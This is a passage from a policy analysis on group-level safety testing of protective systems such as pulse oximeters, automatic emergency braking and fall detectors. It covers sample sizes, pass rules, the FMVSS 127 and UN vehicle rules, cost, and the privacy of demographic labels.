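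Fitzpatrick V–VI: 0.51 × 40% + 0.49 × 16% = 28.2%.

Even if the comparison group were labeled correctly, the measured gap would shrink to about 18 points with the Monk scale and 12 points with the Fitzpatrick scale.

The Monk scale is better but still coarse. *Raising the standard for skin tone labels* (Diamantidis, Ingvar and colleagues, 2026) compared it with instrument readings from 517 dermatology patients in the Netherlands. Among the three Monk groups that the FDA proposes for oximeter tests, the middle group's measured skin color overlapped by 67 percent with the lightest group's and by 63 percent with the darkest group's. But patients' own Monk ratings agreed closely with the investigators', so a large study of home users could collect self-ratings cheaply.

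An instrument is the safer choice for checking which skin tones a study included, but a color chart can still predict errors well. In *Utility of skin tone on pulse oximetry in critically ill patients*, a study of 128 people, the Monk scale, a color chart, tracked oximeter error best of eight skin tone measurements. The oximeters read 2.4 points higher on dark skin than on lighter skin, with a confidence interval of 0.5 to 4.3 points. Recording both measures takes little extra work and lets others check whether the result depends on which one is used.

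### Labeling people in photographs

Annotators can't measure the skin tone of a stranger in a street image with an instrument, so they have to guess it. As in the skin tone studies, they can usually do this only for people who are close and unobstructed, and these are also the people detectors find most easily.

Agreement between annotators doesn't prove that they are right. Two annotators can both mistake a short woman in a hooded coat for a child. Labeling also can't make up for people missing from the images. Li and colleagues left skin tone unlabeled in their European images because so few dark-skinned people appeared in them.

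Labeling identifiable passersby by apparent race or disability also raises privacy problems. The labels are sensitive guesses about people who never agreed to take part, and European data protection law restricts the use of such data. Blurring faces protects people's identity, but it changes the image the detector processes and hides some of the skin annotators need to see to judge skin tone.

Testers can avoid much of this by recruiting volunteers. They can ask people's ages, measure their height and skin color, include wheelchair users, and film everyone on the same streets in the same light. But volunteers who know they are in a test may not behave like ordinary pedestrians, so a staged test works best alongside a sample of real traffic.

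### Children at night and other combined groups

A system may protect children fairly well overall and work fairly well at night, but still miss most children at night. Testers have to check such combinations directly, and the number of people in each one shrinks quickly as more factors are combined.

The American street images that Li and colleagues used appear to include only three children at night. The eight detectors missed 38 percent of adults at night on average. A detector that missed children at the same rate would miss all three 5.4 percent of the time (0.377³), just above the usual 5 percent cutoff for statistical significance. So even if a detector missed all three, the result wouldn't be statistically significant evidence that it misses children more often than adults.

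*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how large a disparity must be in a group of a given size before it counts as evidence. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of a gap that chance can't explain. This prevents developers from sacrificing accuracy to fix gaps that are only noise. But a group with too little data scores zero, the same as a group with no gap. A test report should therefore list groups with too little data as unresolved, not as passing.

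When a test has little data on a group, researchers sometimes estimate that group's miss rate with a statistical model, for instance by assuming that darkness raises the miss rate by the same amount for children as for adults. But the test is supposed to check whether that assumption is true. It is better to stage more crossings with child-sized dummies after dark.

### How many people a test needs

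Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for planning such tests. To tell a miss rate *p*<sub>1</sub> from a miss rate *p*<sub>2</sub>, with equally large groups, the number of people needed in each is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)².

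The 1.96 gives the test at most a 5 percent risk of finding a gap that doesn't exist. The 0.84 gives it 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of finding a gap that does exist. For miss rates of 10 and 5 percent, the formula gives 431, and a slightly more careful version gives 435.

Children made up 2.94 percent of the pedestrians whose age Li and colleagues labeled. The last column shows how large a random sample of pedestrians must be to include enough children.

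| Miss rates to tell apart | People needed per group | Random sample with that many children |
|---|---|---|
| 44% and 24% | about 85 | 2,900 |
| 10% and 5% | about 435 | 14,800 |
| 10% and 8% | about 3,200 | 109,000 |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,300 | 78,000 |

As detectors improve, gaps between groups shrink in percentage points, which makes them harder to measure, even if one group's miss rate is still double the other's.

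A random sample of 14,800 would also include over 14,000 adults, far more than the test needs. With so many adults, about 290 children would be enough by the same formula, but finding them would still take a random sample of nearly 10,000 people. Recruiting a fixed number from each group takes far fewer people. Singh and colleagues show that the best split recruits more people from the group whose results vary more. For miss rates of 10 and 5 percent, that means about 490 people from the first group and 350 from the second, only about 20 fewer in total than equal groups would need.

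Their formula can also include a tolerance, which is the largest gap allowed between groups. To show that a true gap of 5 points exceeds a tolerance of 2, a test has to detect the remaining 3 points. That takes about 1,200 people per group, instead of 435 with no tolerance.

Roy and colleagues stress that only real cases count toward a miss rate. If one patient in 20 has the disease that a device is meant to detect, finding 435 sick people in each group requires testing about 8,700 patients per group.

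Even a very large study can include too few cases from a small group to measure its results precisely. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covered 45,602 women, but 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cases of cancer. Among 35 cancers in images from one brand of X-ray machine, screening with AI found two fewer than screening by people alone. That is a difference of 5.7 percentage points, with a margin of error running from 14.3 points fewer to no difference.

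A test dataset can be too small to analyze by sex, even though men and women each make up about half of the population. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, a review of radiology software, found that 67 percent of the reported datasets for testing tuberculosis detection might be too small for this analysis. The minimum sample for developing a model can also include few people from some groups. In *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, a standard calculation gives a minimum of 511 patients for a kidney-injury model. A random sample of that size would include about 370 white, 40 Black and 13 Asian patients, and only some of them would develop the condition.

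The nighttime EuroCity images include only 68 children, so a measured miss rate of 50 percent would be uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. A test with no misses also leaves uncertainty. If the true miss rate is 1 percent, a test of 300 people will have no misses about 5 percent of the time (0.99<sup>300</sup>), so after 300 successes in a row, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is no higher than about 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives this upper limit for other test sizes, though it is too rough for very small tests. A car that stops for a dummy in all five runs of a track test could still hit it in up to 45 percent of such encounters.

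Comparing many groups creates false alarms. With 20 comparisons at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent if the comparisons are independent. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses a common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which makes the statistical test stricter in proportion to the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons, it nearly doubles the number of people needed to keep the same power, from 435 to about 830 per group. Without those extra people, the correction makes testers more likely to overlook a real gap, which is worse in a safety test than a false alarm. It is better to choose a few important groups in advance and check any surprising gap in other groups with new data.

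### Why 3,000 readings aren't 3,000 people

Oximeter studies take many readings from each volunteer. Someone whose finger makes the device read 2 points too high at noon will probably get a high reading five minutes later, so the second reading adds less information than a reading from someone new. If each person contributes *m* readings and *r* is the correlation between readings from the same person, then

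effective number of readings = total readings / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*).

In its draft, the FDA asks for 3,000 readings from 150 people, or 20 each. If we assume a correlation of 0.5 between errors in the same person's readings, meaning that half the variation in errors comes from differences between people, the study has as much information as about 286 independent readings. That is 3,000 divided by 10.5, which comes from 1 + 19 × 0.5.

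| Design | Total readings | Independent readings with the same information |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people, 20 readings each | 200 | 19 |
| 150 people, 20 readings each | 3,000 | 286 |
| 150 people, 40 readings each | 6,000 | 293 |
| 300 people, 10 readings each | 3,000 | 545 |

Doubling the readings per person adds almost no information, because with 150 people the effective sample size can never exceed 300 (150 / 0.5). Spreading the same 3,000 readings over twice as many people nearly doubles the information. Repeated readings are still useful for other purposes, such as comparing a person's errors at high and low saturation.

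An analyst who treats repeated readings from the same person as independent will report a margin of error that is far too small. If errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, 3,000 readings treated this way give a margin of 0.07 points on the average, when the true margin is about 0.23. The analyst can avoid this by calculating the margin from repeated random draws of people, each with all their readings, instead of draws of single readings.

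Video can also make a test sample look larger than it is. A pedestrian who appears in 50 consecutive frames is still one pedestrian, and 28,000 images of the same few wheelchairs in one parking lot contain much less information than 28,000 images of different wheelchairs in different places.

### One test, different verdicts

Whether a system passes can depend as much on the rule for passing as on the data. In a hypothetical track test, a car's software misses 4 of 50 children (8 percent) and 12 of 400 adults (3 percent). The table shows the outcome under four kinds of rule: a limit on the pooled miss rate, a minimum standard for every group, a maximum gap between groups, and a confidence bound on either the group standard or the gap. It also includes a significance test, which many studies treat as a rule for passing. The last column shows the outcomes if a test 20 times as large finds the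 same miss rates.

| Rule | Result of the small test | Small test | Large test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled miss rate at most 5% | 3.6% | Pass | Pass |
| Every group's miss rate at most 10% | 8% for children | Pass | Pass |
| Gap at most 4 points | 5 points | Fail | Fail |
| Every group at most 10%, with 95% confidence | Up to 19% for children | Fail | Pass (up to 9.8%) |
| Gap at most 4 points, with 95% confidence | Up to 16 points | Fail | Fail (up to 6.9 points) |
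| No significant difference between groups | *p* = 0.07 | Pass | Fail |

The pooled limit is the weakest rule, because the software could miss 18 percent of the children and still pass. A limit for each group sets a standard of protection that a parent could understand. But without a confidence bound, software that might miss almost one child in five passes the small test.

With this bound, as in the FDA's oximeter draft, a good product can fail a small test and pass a larger one. Even software that missed no one would have to be tested on about 30 children to show a miss rate below 10 percent.

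### "No significant difference" is not equality

A manufacturer is more likely to pass the significance test in the last row if it tests fewer people, because a small sample can rarely rule out equal miss rates. In the invented test, the true gap could be anything from about zero to 16 points, so the only justified conclusion is that the test was too small.

Roy and colleagues list three explanations for an audit that finds no gap: there is no gap, the audit examined the wrong characteristics, or the group was too small. The result looks the same in all three cases. Reporting the smallest gap the test could reliably have detected would help readers recognize when the group was too small.

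*Equivalence testing* reverses the burden of proof. Testers decide in advance how large a difference between groups they would accept, and conclude that the groups are equivalent only if the data rule out a larger one. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* (Watson, Malik and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard method, which requires a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely within the accepted range. Singh and colleagues suggest that outside auditors assume a system is fair and look for evidence against it, while developers might start from the opposite assumption. A regulator deciding whether to approve a safety system should require the developer to start by assuming the system is unfair, because the developer is claiming that it is safe.

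Showing that a system works about equally well for two groups can take a lot of data. If it misses 5 percent of the people in danger in each group, a test needs about 2,000 such people per group to show that the miss rates differ by less than 2 percentage points.

An equivalence test can be much easier to pass when it compares detection rates instead of miss rates. Watson and colleagues demonstrate their method with an acceptable range of 0.80 to 1.25 for the ratio between groups, based on the "four-fifths rule" from US employment guidelines. Suppose a system detects 90 percent of cancers in one group and 75 percent in the other. The ratio of detection rates is 0.83, which is within the range. But the system misses 10 percent of cancers in the first group and 25 percent in the second, so the second group's miss rate is 2.5 times as high. In their main example, showing equivalence takes about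 1,230 patients for detection rates and 11,067 for miss rates, although both describe the same errors.

A difference in percentage points avoids this problem, because it is the same size whether you count misses or detections. Watson and colleagues themselves reject the four-fifths rule as a general standard, noting that a model that finds 95 of 100 cancers in one group and 76 of 100 in another would just meet it. They suggest basing the limit on the number of patients affected instead. If clinicians would accept at most 5 more missed cancers per 100 in one group than in another, the limit should be 5 percentage points.

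### A smaller gap that helps nobody

A more basic weakness of a limit on the gap is that a manufacturer can meet it by making the system worse for the group it serves better. The software from the track test misses 3 percent of adults and 8 percent of children. If an update raised the miss rate for adults to 4.5 percent and changed nothing for children, the gap would fall from 5 points to 3.5, and the software would meet the 4-point limit. In the larger test, the updated software would miss 120 more adults and the same number of children.

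The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the *leveling-down objection* to equality. If equality is good in itself, a change can count as an improvement in one way even though it harms some people and benefits no one. The objection is hard to answer for a safety system, because making a car hit more adults makes nobody safer.

Limits on the gap can also favor the worse of two real detectors. Based on the results from Li and colleagues, CSP would pass a 15-point limit on the gap between children and adults and Faster R-CNN would fail it, even though Faster R-CNN missed only about half as many children.

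Adding a pooled limit doesn't reliably prevent leveling down. After the harmful update, the track-test software has a pooled miss rate of 4.9 percent, which is within the pooled limit of 5 percent. It also meets the 10 percent limit for every group and the 4-point limit on the gap. Testers would have to compare it with the previous version to find that it had become worse.

Measuring gaps between groups is still useful. A system that misses 1 percent of adults and 9 percent of children meets the limit for every group, but its result for adults shows that much better protection is possible. A large gap should therefore be investigated and, where possible, fixed by reducing misses in the group that has more of them. Approval should depend mainly on a limit on every group's miss rate, with a confidence bound, and on a rule that no update may make any group less safe without a strong reason.

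### Testing the whole action

A detector's score measures protection only indirectly. The test should measure whether the car stops, or whether the nurse gets an alarm, using the sensors, threshold and delays of the finished product. In track tests, testers should also record the speed at impact, because a count of misses does not include late detections.

Testers must use the product's own threshold, because gaps between groups change with the threshold. Average precision summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it can't show how a system performs at the one that determines whether a car brakes. If customers can change the setting, as hospitals can with an oximeter alarm, testers need to cover the range customers are likely to use.

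Testers should also report false alarms, because any system can miss fewer cases by sounding more often. For software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, Roy and colleagues recommend comparing missed cases across groups at a fixed alarm rate.

Many protective systems rely on people as well as AI, so tests should include those people's decisions. The breast screening study compared whole screening processes, including *arbitration*, the step that settles disagreements between readers. An AI reader might miss more cancers in one group without harming that group if arbitration catches them. The process might also miss cancers that the AI found, if the arbitrators overrule it.

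### Testing again after an update

An updated system needs a new test because an update can widen a gap between groups, as adding trees to the kidney-injury model did. Under the FDA's draft, significant changes to an oximeter's sensor or algorithm would likely need a new 510(k) application.

Retesting can be much cheaper than the first test if the developer runs both versions on the same recordings. Suppose the old software misses 50 of 500 children and the new one misses 65. If these results came from two separate tests, the miss rates of 10 and 13 percent would be too close to tell apart. But comparing the results for each child might show that the new version finds 10 children the old one missed and misses 25 the old one found. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would occur only about 2 percent of the time.

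Drift can widen a gap between groups even when the system isn't updated. Roy and colleagues tested an automatic monitor that adds up small departures from the expected gap and raises an alarm when the total gets too large. In their simulations, an alarm setting tuned on one population didn't work reliably on another, so a hospital would have to tune the monitor on its own patients.

After developers have adjusted the software a few times to find the children in the test recordings, its score on those recordings no longer indicates how well it will find other children. An independent tester can prevent this by keeping some recordings secret and replacing them regularly.

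## What should approval of vehicles and other protective systems require?

Regulators should require a minimum level of protection for every group, enough tests to prove it, and checks that continue after sale. No vehicle rule yet requires all three. The US braking standard has a separate test for children, but only in one daylight scenario. The new United Nations rules for driverless cars require monitoring after sale but leave much of the testing to the manufacturer.

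### What the US standard tests

The US standard for automatic braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, tests the whole car on a track. The car must brake for a dummy without touching it, in daylight and in near darkness. NHTSA chose two dummies, one the size of an average man and one the size of a six- or seven-year-old. The adult dummy crosses the road, stands in it or walks along it. The child dummy appears in only one scenario, where it runs out from in front of two parked vehicles.

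The agency runs the child test only in daylight, because children very rarely run out from behind parked cars at night. That is a fair reason to skip this scenario after dark. The agency said it lacked the research to use the child dummy more widely, such as on an open road at night. Yet research detectors did worst with children in the dark, when they missed nearly two-thirds of them.

Many people and organizations asked for a wider range of dummies while the agency was writing the standard.

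| Request | The agency's answer in 2024 |
|---|---|
| A dummy of a small woman | It knew of no standard that defines one, and the two existing dummies represent pedestrians reasonably well |
| Dummies with wheelchairs, walkers or canes | These need more development, and the agency will follow their progress |
| A slower dummy, to represent some older people | A car has more time to avoid someone who crosses slowly |
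| Clothing other than a black shirt and blue pants | The agency doesn't know enough to specify any |
| A dummy whose face isn't white | The skin color must fall within a range from very dark to very light |

The answer on skin color achieves little. The dummy wears long sleeves and long pants, so a camera records only the skin of its face and hands. The standard also doesn't require separate results for a light and a dark dummy.

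NHTSA added that commenters had sent no data showing that current systems fail to detect a wide range of skin tones. The best research so far gives no strong reason to think they do. But NHTSA's reply puts the burden of proof on the public, who can't easily test cars, whereas the FDA's draft for oximeters puts it on the manufacturer. The same reply would also be a poor answer for wheelchair users, because nobody has published how often these systems miss them.

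In track tests by Kidd and Spivey, two of three cars didn't slow at all for an adult dummy wearing clothing with reflective strips. A car could pass every pedestrian test in FMVSS 127 and still hit a road worker wearing such clothing at night.

The deadline for meeting the standard remains 2029 unless NHTSA finalizes its proposal to move it to 2031. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a group representing carmakers challenged the standard in court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the next month, and it was still on hold in April 2026.

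The government is also late in adding pedestrian braking to its consumer ratings, which it had planned to do from the 2026 model year. Shepardson (2025) reports that the agency postponed the change by a year after carmakers complained that it hadn't published all the test procedures.

### Ratings and rules for driverless cars

Few other vehicle rules test any group separately.

| Rule | Status | Group tested separately |
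|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 127 (United States) | Binding from 2029, or from 2031 if the agency delays it | Children, in one daylight scenario |
| Euro NCAP (Europe) | Voluntary ratings | Children, with a child dummy |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Adopted in June 2026 | None mentioned in published summaries |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (United Kingdom) | Law, with details left to separate safety principles | None named in the Act |
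| AI Act (European Union) | Law, but its data rules don't apply directly to cars | None |

Euro NCAP, Europe's consumer rating program, tests some situations that the US standard, FMVSS 127, leaves out, such as a car turning into a pedestrian's path. According to NHTSA, turns account for about 48 percent of US pedestrian crashes but only about 5 percent of pedestrian deaths. Euro NCAP can give a car a poor rating but can't stop the carmaker from selling it. The UN's binding rule on automatic braking, Regulation 152, is more lenient than the US standard. Commenters told NHTSA that the regulation allows a car to hit the dummy at up to 25 mph in some tests.

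The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless cars on June 24, 2026. Manufacturers must give authorities a *safety case*, which is structured evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk. According to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), they must also monitor and report on their cars' performance in use, and the cars must store driving data. The forum adopted both a global technical regulation and a UN regulation, which may be why reports of the start date differ. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027, while ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gives about a month after adoption.

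GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, reports that a Japanese official who helped lead the work said the rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits driverless cars, which meet far more situations than anyone could stage on a track. But it lets the manufacturer decide which groups of people to examine, unless the authority that reviews the safety case asks for more.

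The UK's Automated Vehicles Act also sets a general goal. The government must write safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall. The Act does mention older and disabled people, but as passengers in self-driving taxis and buses.

A general safety goal, like a pooled limit, can hide harm to one group. Suppose human drivers in one city injure 100 adult and 10 child pedestrians a year, and driverless cars covering the same distance would injure 50 adults and 12 children. Total injuries would fall from 110 to 62, but children would be worse off. An authority could call that an unreasonable risk to children, but a goal for overall safety wouldn't require it to.

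The EU's AI Act classes safety software in cars as high-risk but leaves its regulation to vehicle law. The Act's requirement for representative data therefore doesn't bind carmakers directly. The European Commission only has to take it into account when writing future vehicle rules. The Commission has proposed treating AI medical devices similarly.

The United States has no separate standard for what a driverless car must recognize. FMVSS 127 will cover driverless cars too, and NHTSA plans to ask for comments on how to test their behavior. It has also proposed changing the brake standard to suit cars without a human driver. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that driverless cars would still have to stop within the same distance. That requirement doesn't test whether a car recognizes a person. NHTSA also withdrew AV STEP,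 a proposed program that would have let companies volunteer their driverless cars for closer federal oversight.

### Six requirements from the oximeter record

Each weakness in the oximeter rules suggests a requirement for other protective systems.

| What went wrong with oximeters | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A limit on pooled error let large errors on darker skin pass | A limit on every group's miss rate |
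| Manufacturers could ignore the FDA's advice on skin color | Binding rules |
| Two dark-skinned volunteers could be enough | A set minimum of people or test runs for each group |
| Three-quarters of recent public summaries didn't mention race or skin color | Published results for each group |
| Older models stayed on sale without new tests | A deadline for retesting products already on sale |
| The error persisted for decades after researchers reported it | Monitoring of results in actual use |

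The limit on each group's miss rate matters most, because a manufacturer could meet the other five requirements and still sell a system that protects one group badly. Carmakers already have to meet such a limit for children in the one FMVSS 127 scenario that tests for them, where the car may not touch the dummy. The next tests should cover children at night, people in reflective clothing and wheelchair users. Testing for skin tone is less urgent for cars than for oximeters, because the best pedestrian studies found almost no gap between skin tones. Testers could still check for one cheaply by changing the color of the dummy.

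### No approval before sale

The FDA reviews a medical oximeter before anyone can sell it, but a US carmaker certifies its own cars. The government may test a car later and take action against the company if the car fails. NHTSA points out that carmakers don't have to use the agency's tests, as long as they take due care to ensure that their cars would pass. A rule on testing across different groups of people would therefore have to specify what evidence a carmaker needs before it certifies a car, and let the agency demand that evidence.

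FMVSS 127 is mandatory, even though carmakers certify their own compliance. If it included a group test, carmakers would have to comply, whereas oximeter manufacturers could ignore the FDA's 2013 guidance. But carmakers could ignore advice published alongside the standard. In the final rule, the agency "encourages manufacturers to consider" designing systems that detect all pedestrians, whatever color they wear. This is less specific than the FDA's guidance, which gave a number of dark-skinned volunteers to include in testing.

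The agency runs each test once, and a car that touches the dummy doesn't get a second try. This pushes carmakers to leave a wide margin. A car that fails one run in ten would have an 88 percent chance of failing at least once in 20 runs.

But one successful run is very little evidence about a particular group. It takes about 30 successes in a row to show that the failure rate is below 10 percent. Carmakers could run these tests and keep the recordings, and the agency could repeat a few.

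### People who can't choose the car

A warning label on an oximeter can help a nurse or a hospital buyer, but a pedestrian can't read a label on an approaching car or ask for a different model. Published results would still be useful to those who can act on a pedestrian's behalf, such as insurers, rating programs and companies that buy large fleets.

Ratings do influence carmakers. IIHS says its pedestrian tests, which it introduced in 2019 and later extended to darkness, are part of the reason current systems can typically detect pedestrians. But ratings don't get safety features into every car. When the US government rated vehicles on electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, and rear cameras but didn't yet require them, about 70 percent of vehicles had them, according to NHTSA. The share could be lower for features that protect pedestrians. Publishing results is therefore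 no substitute for a binding minimum.

### Several sensors and frequent updates

The pass rule should apply to the whole car, as it does in FMVSS 127, because a car whose camera misses children more often than adults may still protect both equally if its radar detects the children. The carmaker FCA asked NHTSA to test only sensing and recognition, but the agency declined because its purpose is to prevent crashes. It noted that carmakers may, for example, make up for weaker recognition with stronger brakes.

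Strong brakes can make up for a late detection at low speeds but may not at higher ones, and they can't make up for a complete miss. Tests for each group should therefore include the highest speeds and the dimmest light at which the carmaker says the system works. The carmaker should also record when the car first detects each dummy, because a car can pass both tests even if it stops far from the adult dummy and just short of the child one.

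A software update can make earlier test results out of date. An oximeter's accuracy usually stays about the same after sale, but a car's software can change overnight. US law forbids a carmaker to knowingly disable required safety equipment in a car it has sold, but FMVSS 127 doesn't require new tests for each group after an update. It should, because an update can widen the gap between groups, as an update to the kidney-injury model did.

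Software updates also make it easier to fix products people already own. A hospital usually has to replace a biased oximeter, but a carmaker can send a better detector to every car whose computer can run it. Regulators could ask more of carmakers than of oximeter manufacturers for this reason. When a new version detects children sooner, the company should have to offer it to owners of older cars with the same hardware.

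### Finding misses without a blood test

Near misses on the road have no equivalent of the oximeter studies' blood tests, so carmakers would have to create one.

In an ordinary car, the driver can provide the second measurement. If the driver brakes hard when the software has detected nothing ahead, the car could save a few seconds of video for an annotator to check for a pedestrian. Many of these clips would show a squirrel or a red light, but the rest would show pedestrians the software missed in real driving.

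A driverless car has no driver to check it, but its recordings can show how late it detected someone. Software can trace the person back from the moment of detection to the first frame in which they appear. Neither this method nor a driver's check finds someone whom both the car and the driver overlook. For those cases, crash reports need to include the injured person's age and any mobility aid.

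The UN rules already require manufacturers of driverless cars to store data and report on performance, and authorities could ask for results by group in the same reports. Draft guidance for the rules, described by GlobalAutoRegs, covers safety monitoring on the road and tests to confirm the manufacturer's evidence. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, an international federation of motoring clubs, calls the rules a beginning and wants regulation to change as evidence from the road accumulates, but that evidence would include results by group only if someone collects them.

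### Would group tests delay systems that save lives?

Any new requirement could delay a technology that helps every group. NHTSA estimated that FMVSS 127 would prevent 362 deaths over the lifetime of each model year's cars, 238 of them among pedestrians. By that estimate, the proposed two-year delay could lead to up to about 720 more deaths. The real number would be lower, because some carmakers will meet the standard early.

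Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary in a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). The group found it especially confusing that the government is hurrying driverless cars, which use automatic braking, onto the road at the same time. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, replied in effect that carmakers need the time because the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

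Holding back automatic braking until it works equally well for everyone could lose many lives, by a rough calculation. Suppose one group accounts for a tenth of the 238 pedestrian lives, and current systems save only half as many people in that group as they should. The gap then leads to 12 deaths per model year. Delaying the whole system by a year to close the gap would lead to 226 deaths that current systems would have prevented, and the improved system would need 19 model years to make up for them.

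Regulators should not delay automatic braking because it detects some groups less reliably, as long as it makes every group safer than having no system. They can require results for each group before approval and set a later deadline for meeting the limits. Without a penalty, that deadline would be only a promise, like the promise of further tests that came with DermaSensor's approval. The penalty should be a fine or a recall to fix the software, because turning off automatic braking would leave everyone less protected.

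Regulators have a stronger reason to require separate results for each group before sale when a system's mistakes can leave people worse off than if they had no system, as an oximeter's mistakes can.

The US agency is taking comments on its proposal to give carmakers two more years, and has asked for performance data. If it grants the extra time, it could ask for results broken down by group in return. A carmaker that is still improving its braking in low light could also test it with a child dummy in the dark.

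### Cost

Carmakers already object to the cost of FMVSS 127, even without further group tests. John Bozzella, president of the industry group that sued, argued that the standard would make vehicles more expensive without really improving safety, according to Harris and colleagues.

NHTSA estimated the cost at $354 million a year and the benefits at $6.2 billion, on the more cautious of its two calculations. The cost estimate may be too low, because NHTSA assumed that only 5 percent of new vehicles would need extra hardware, at a total of $72 million, and now says the technology has progressed less than the agency expected. But if every vehicle needed the hardware, the total cost would rise to about $1.7 billion, still less than a third of the estimated benefits.

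Extra test runs would add much less than that. A carmaker that tested four more dummies, each 30 times by day and 30 times by night, would need 240 runs. At 15 minutes a run, that is 60 hours on the track for each car model. Developing reliable dummies and fixing the problems they reveal would cost more, but carmakers could share the dummies.

Small manufacturers have the strongest case for relief because they sell too few cars to spread the cost of testing widely. A small oximeter company would similarly struggle to pay for a study of 150 people. FMVSS 127 gives small manufacturers an extra year to comply. Suppliers that serve several carmakers do much of the development, so a supplier could test its sensors and software on each group once and share the results. The small manufacturer would then need fewer runs to check that the system works in its own car.

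### Tuning to the test

A carmaker may train its software to recognize the test dummies very well but do little for people who look different from them. The Honda CR-V, for instance, did well in an IIHS night test but usually hit the dummy in the later clothing tests. If the tests added one dummy in a wheelchair, carmakers could tune their software to that particular wheelchair, and it might still fail to recognize people in other kinds.

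The best reply is to vary the test, as FMVSS 127 already does in other ways. NHTSA may test on a road with no lane markings, or with one or two lines of any color. It kept this freedom so that carmakers would design for all kinds of roads. It may also test with any setting that a driver could select. It could treat clothing the same way by publishing a range of colors and reflective materials and choosing from it without notice. Carmakers then couldn't tune their software to one outfit.

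The agency must write standards in objective terms and show that carmakers can meet them. A published range with measured reflectivity should be objective enough. Showing that carmakers can meet the standards would require new tests of current cars, because some now fail completely with reflective strips.

New dummies are harder to develop. A dummy has to look like a person to radar as well as to a camera, and even the movement of its legs affects the radar signal. When the agency tried out bicycle and motorcycle dummies, it found design problems. A test using a wheelchair dummy with the wrong radar signal could reward carmakers for detecting something not found on real streets. Until good dummies are available, carmakers could run their detectors on recordings of volunteers who use wheelchairs every day, and publish how many of them the detectors miss.

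### Collecting sensitive data

Monitoring by group means labeling passersby without their consent, and a company or government could misuse the labels, for example to track where disabled people go.

Track tests with dummies or volunteers avoid this problem, so they should provide most of the evidence for approval. For monitoring on the road, a company could label a random sample, publish only totals and delete the recordings once it has counted the misses. Measurements can also replace some labels. For instance, a person's height and distance may be enough to show that a car detects short people late, without anyone guessing who is a child.

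For the cases that remain, vehicle regulators could adopt the conditions in the EU's AI Act. It allows developers of high-risk AI to process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, but only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymous data, wouldn't be enough. Developers must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Banning all use of such data would protect people's privacy but make it much harder to find out which people a car fails to detect.

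### A fall detector

The same requirements can work for a protective system with very different users, such as a wristband that calls for help when the wearer falls. The relevant groups depend on how people fall. Someone who slides out of a wheelchair drops a shorter distance than someone who falls while walking, so the sensor may record a weaker movement.

Wearers can often choose the wristband themselves, so published results would help them directly. They also usually know when it has missed a fall, unless they were unconscious or confused, so the manufacturer could find many misses by asking them. Testing before sale would be the hardest part, because it isn't safe to ask frail people to fall on purpose, and staged falls by healthy volunteers could make the device seem more accurate than it is, as warmed hands do with an oximeter. A regulator should therefore ask the manufacturer to collect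 recordings of real falls after sale, with a minimum number from wheelchair users and others who may fall differently.
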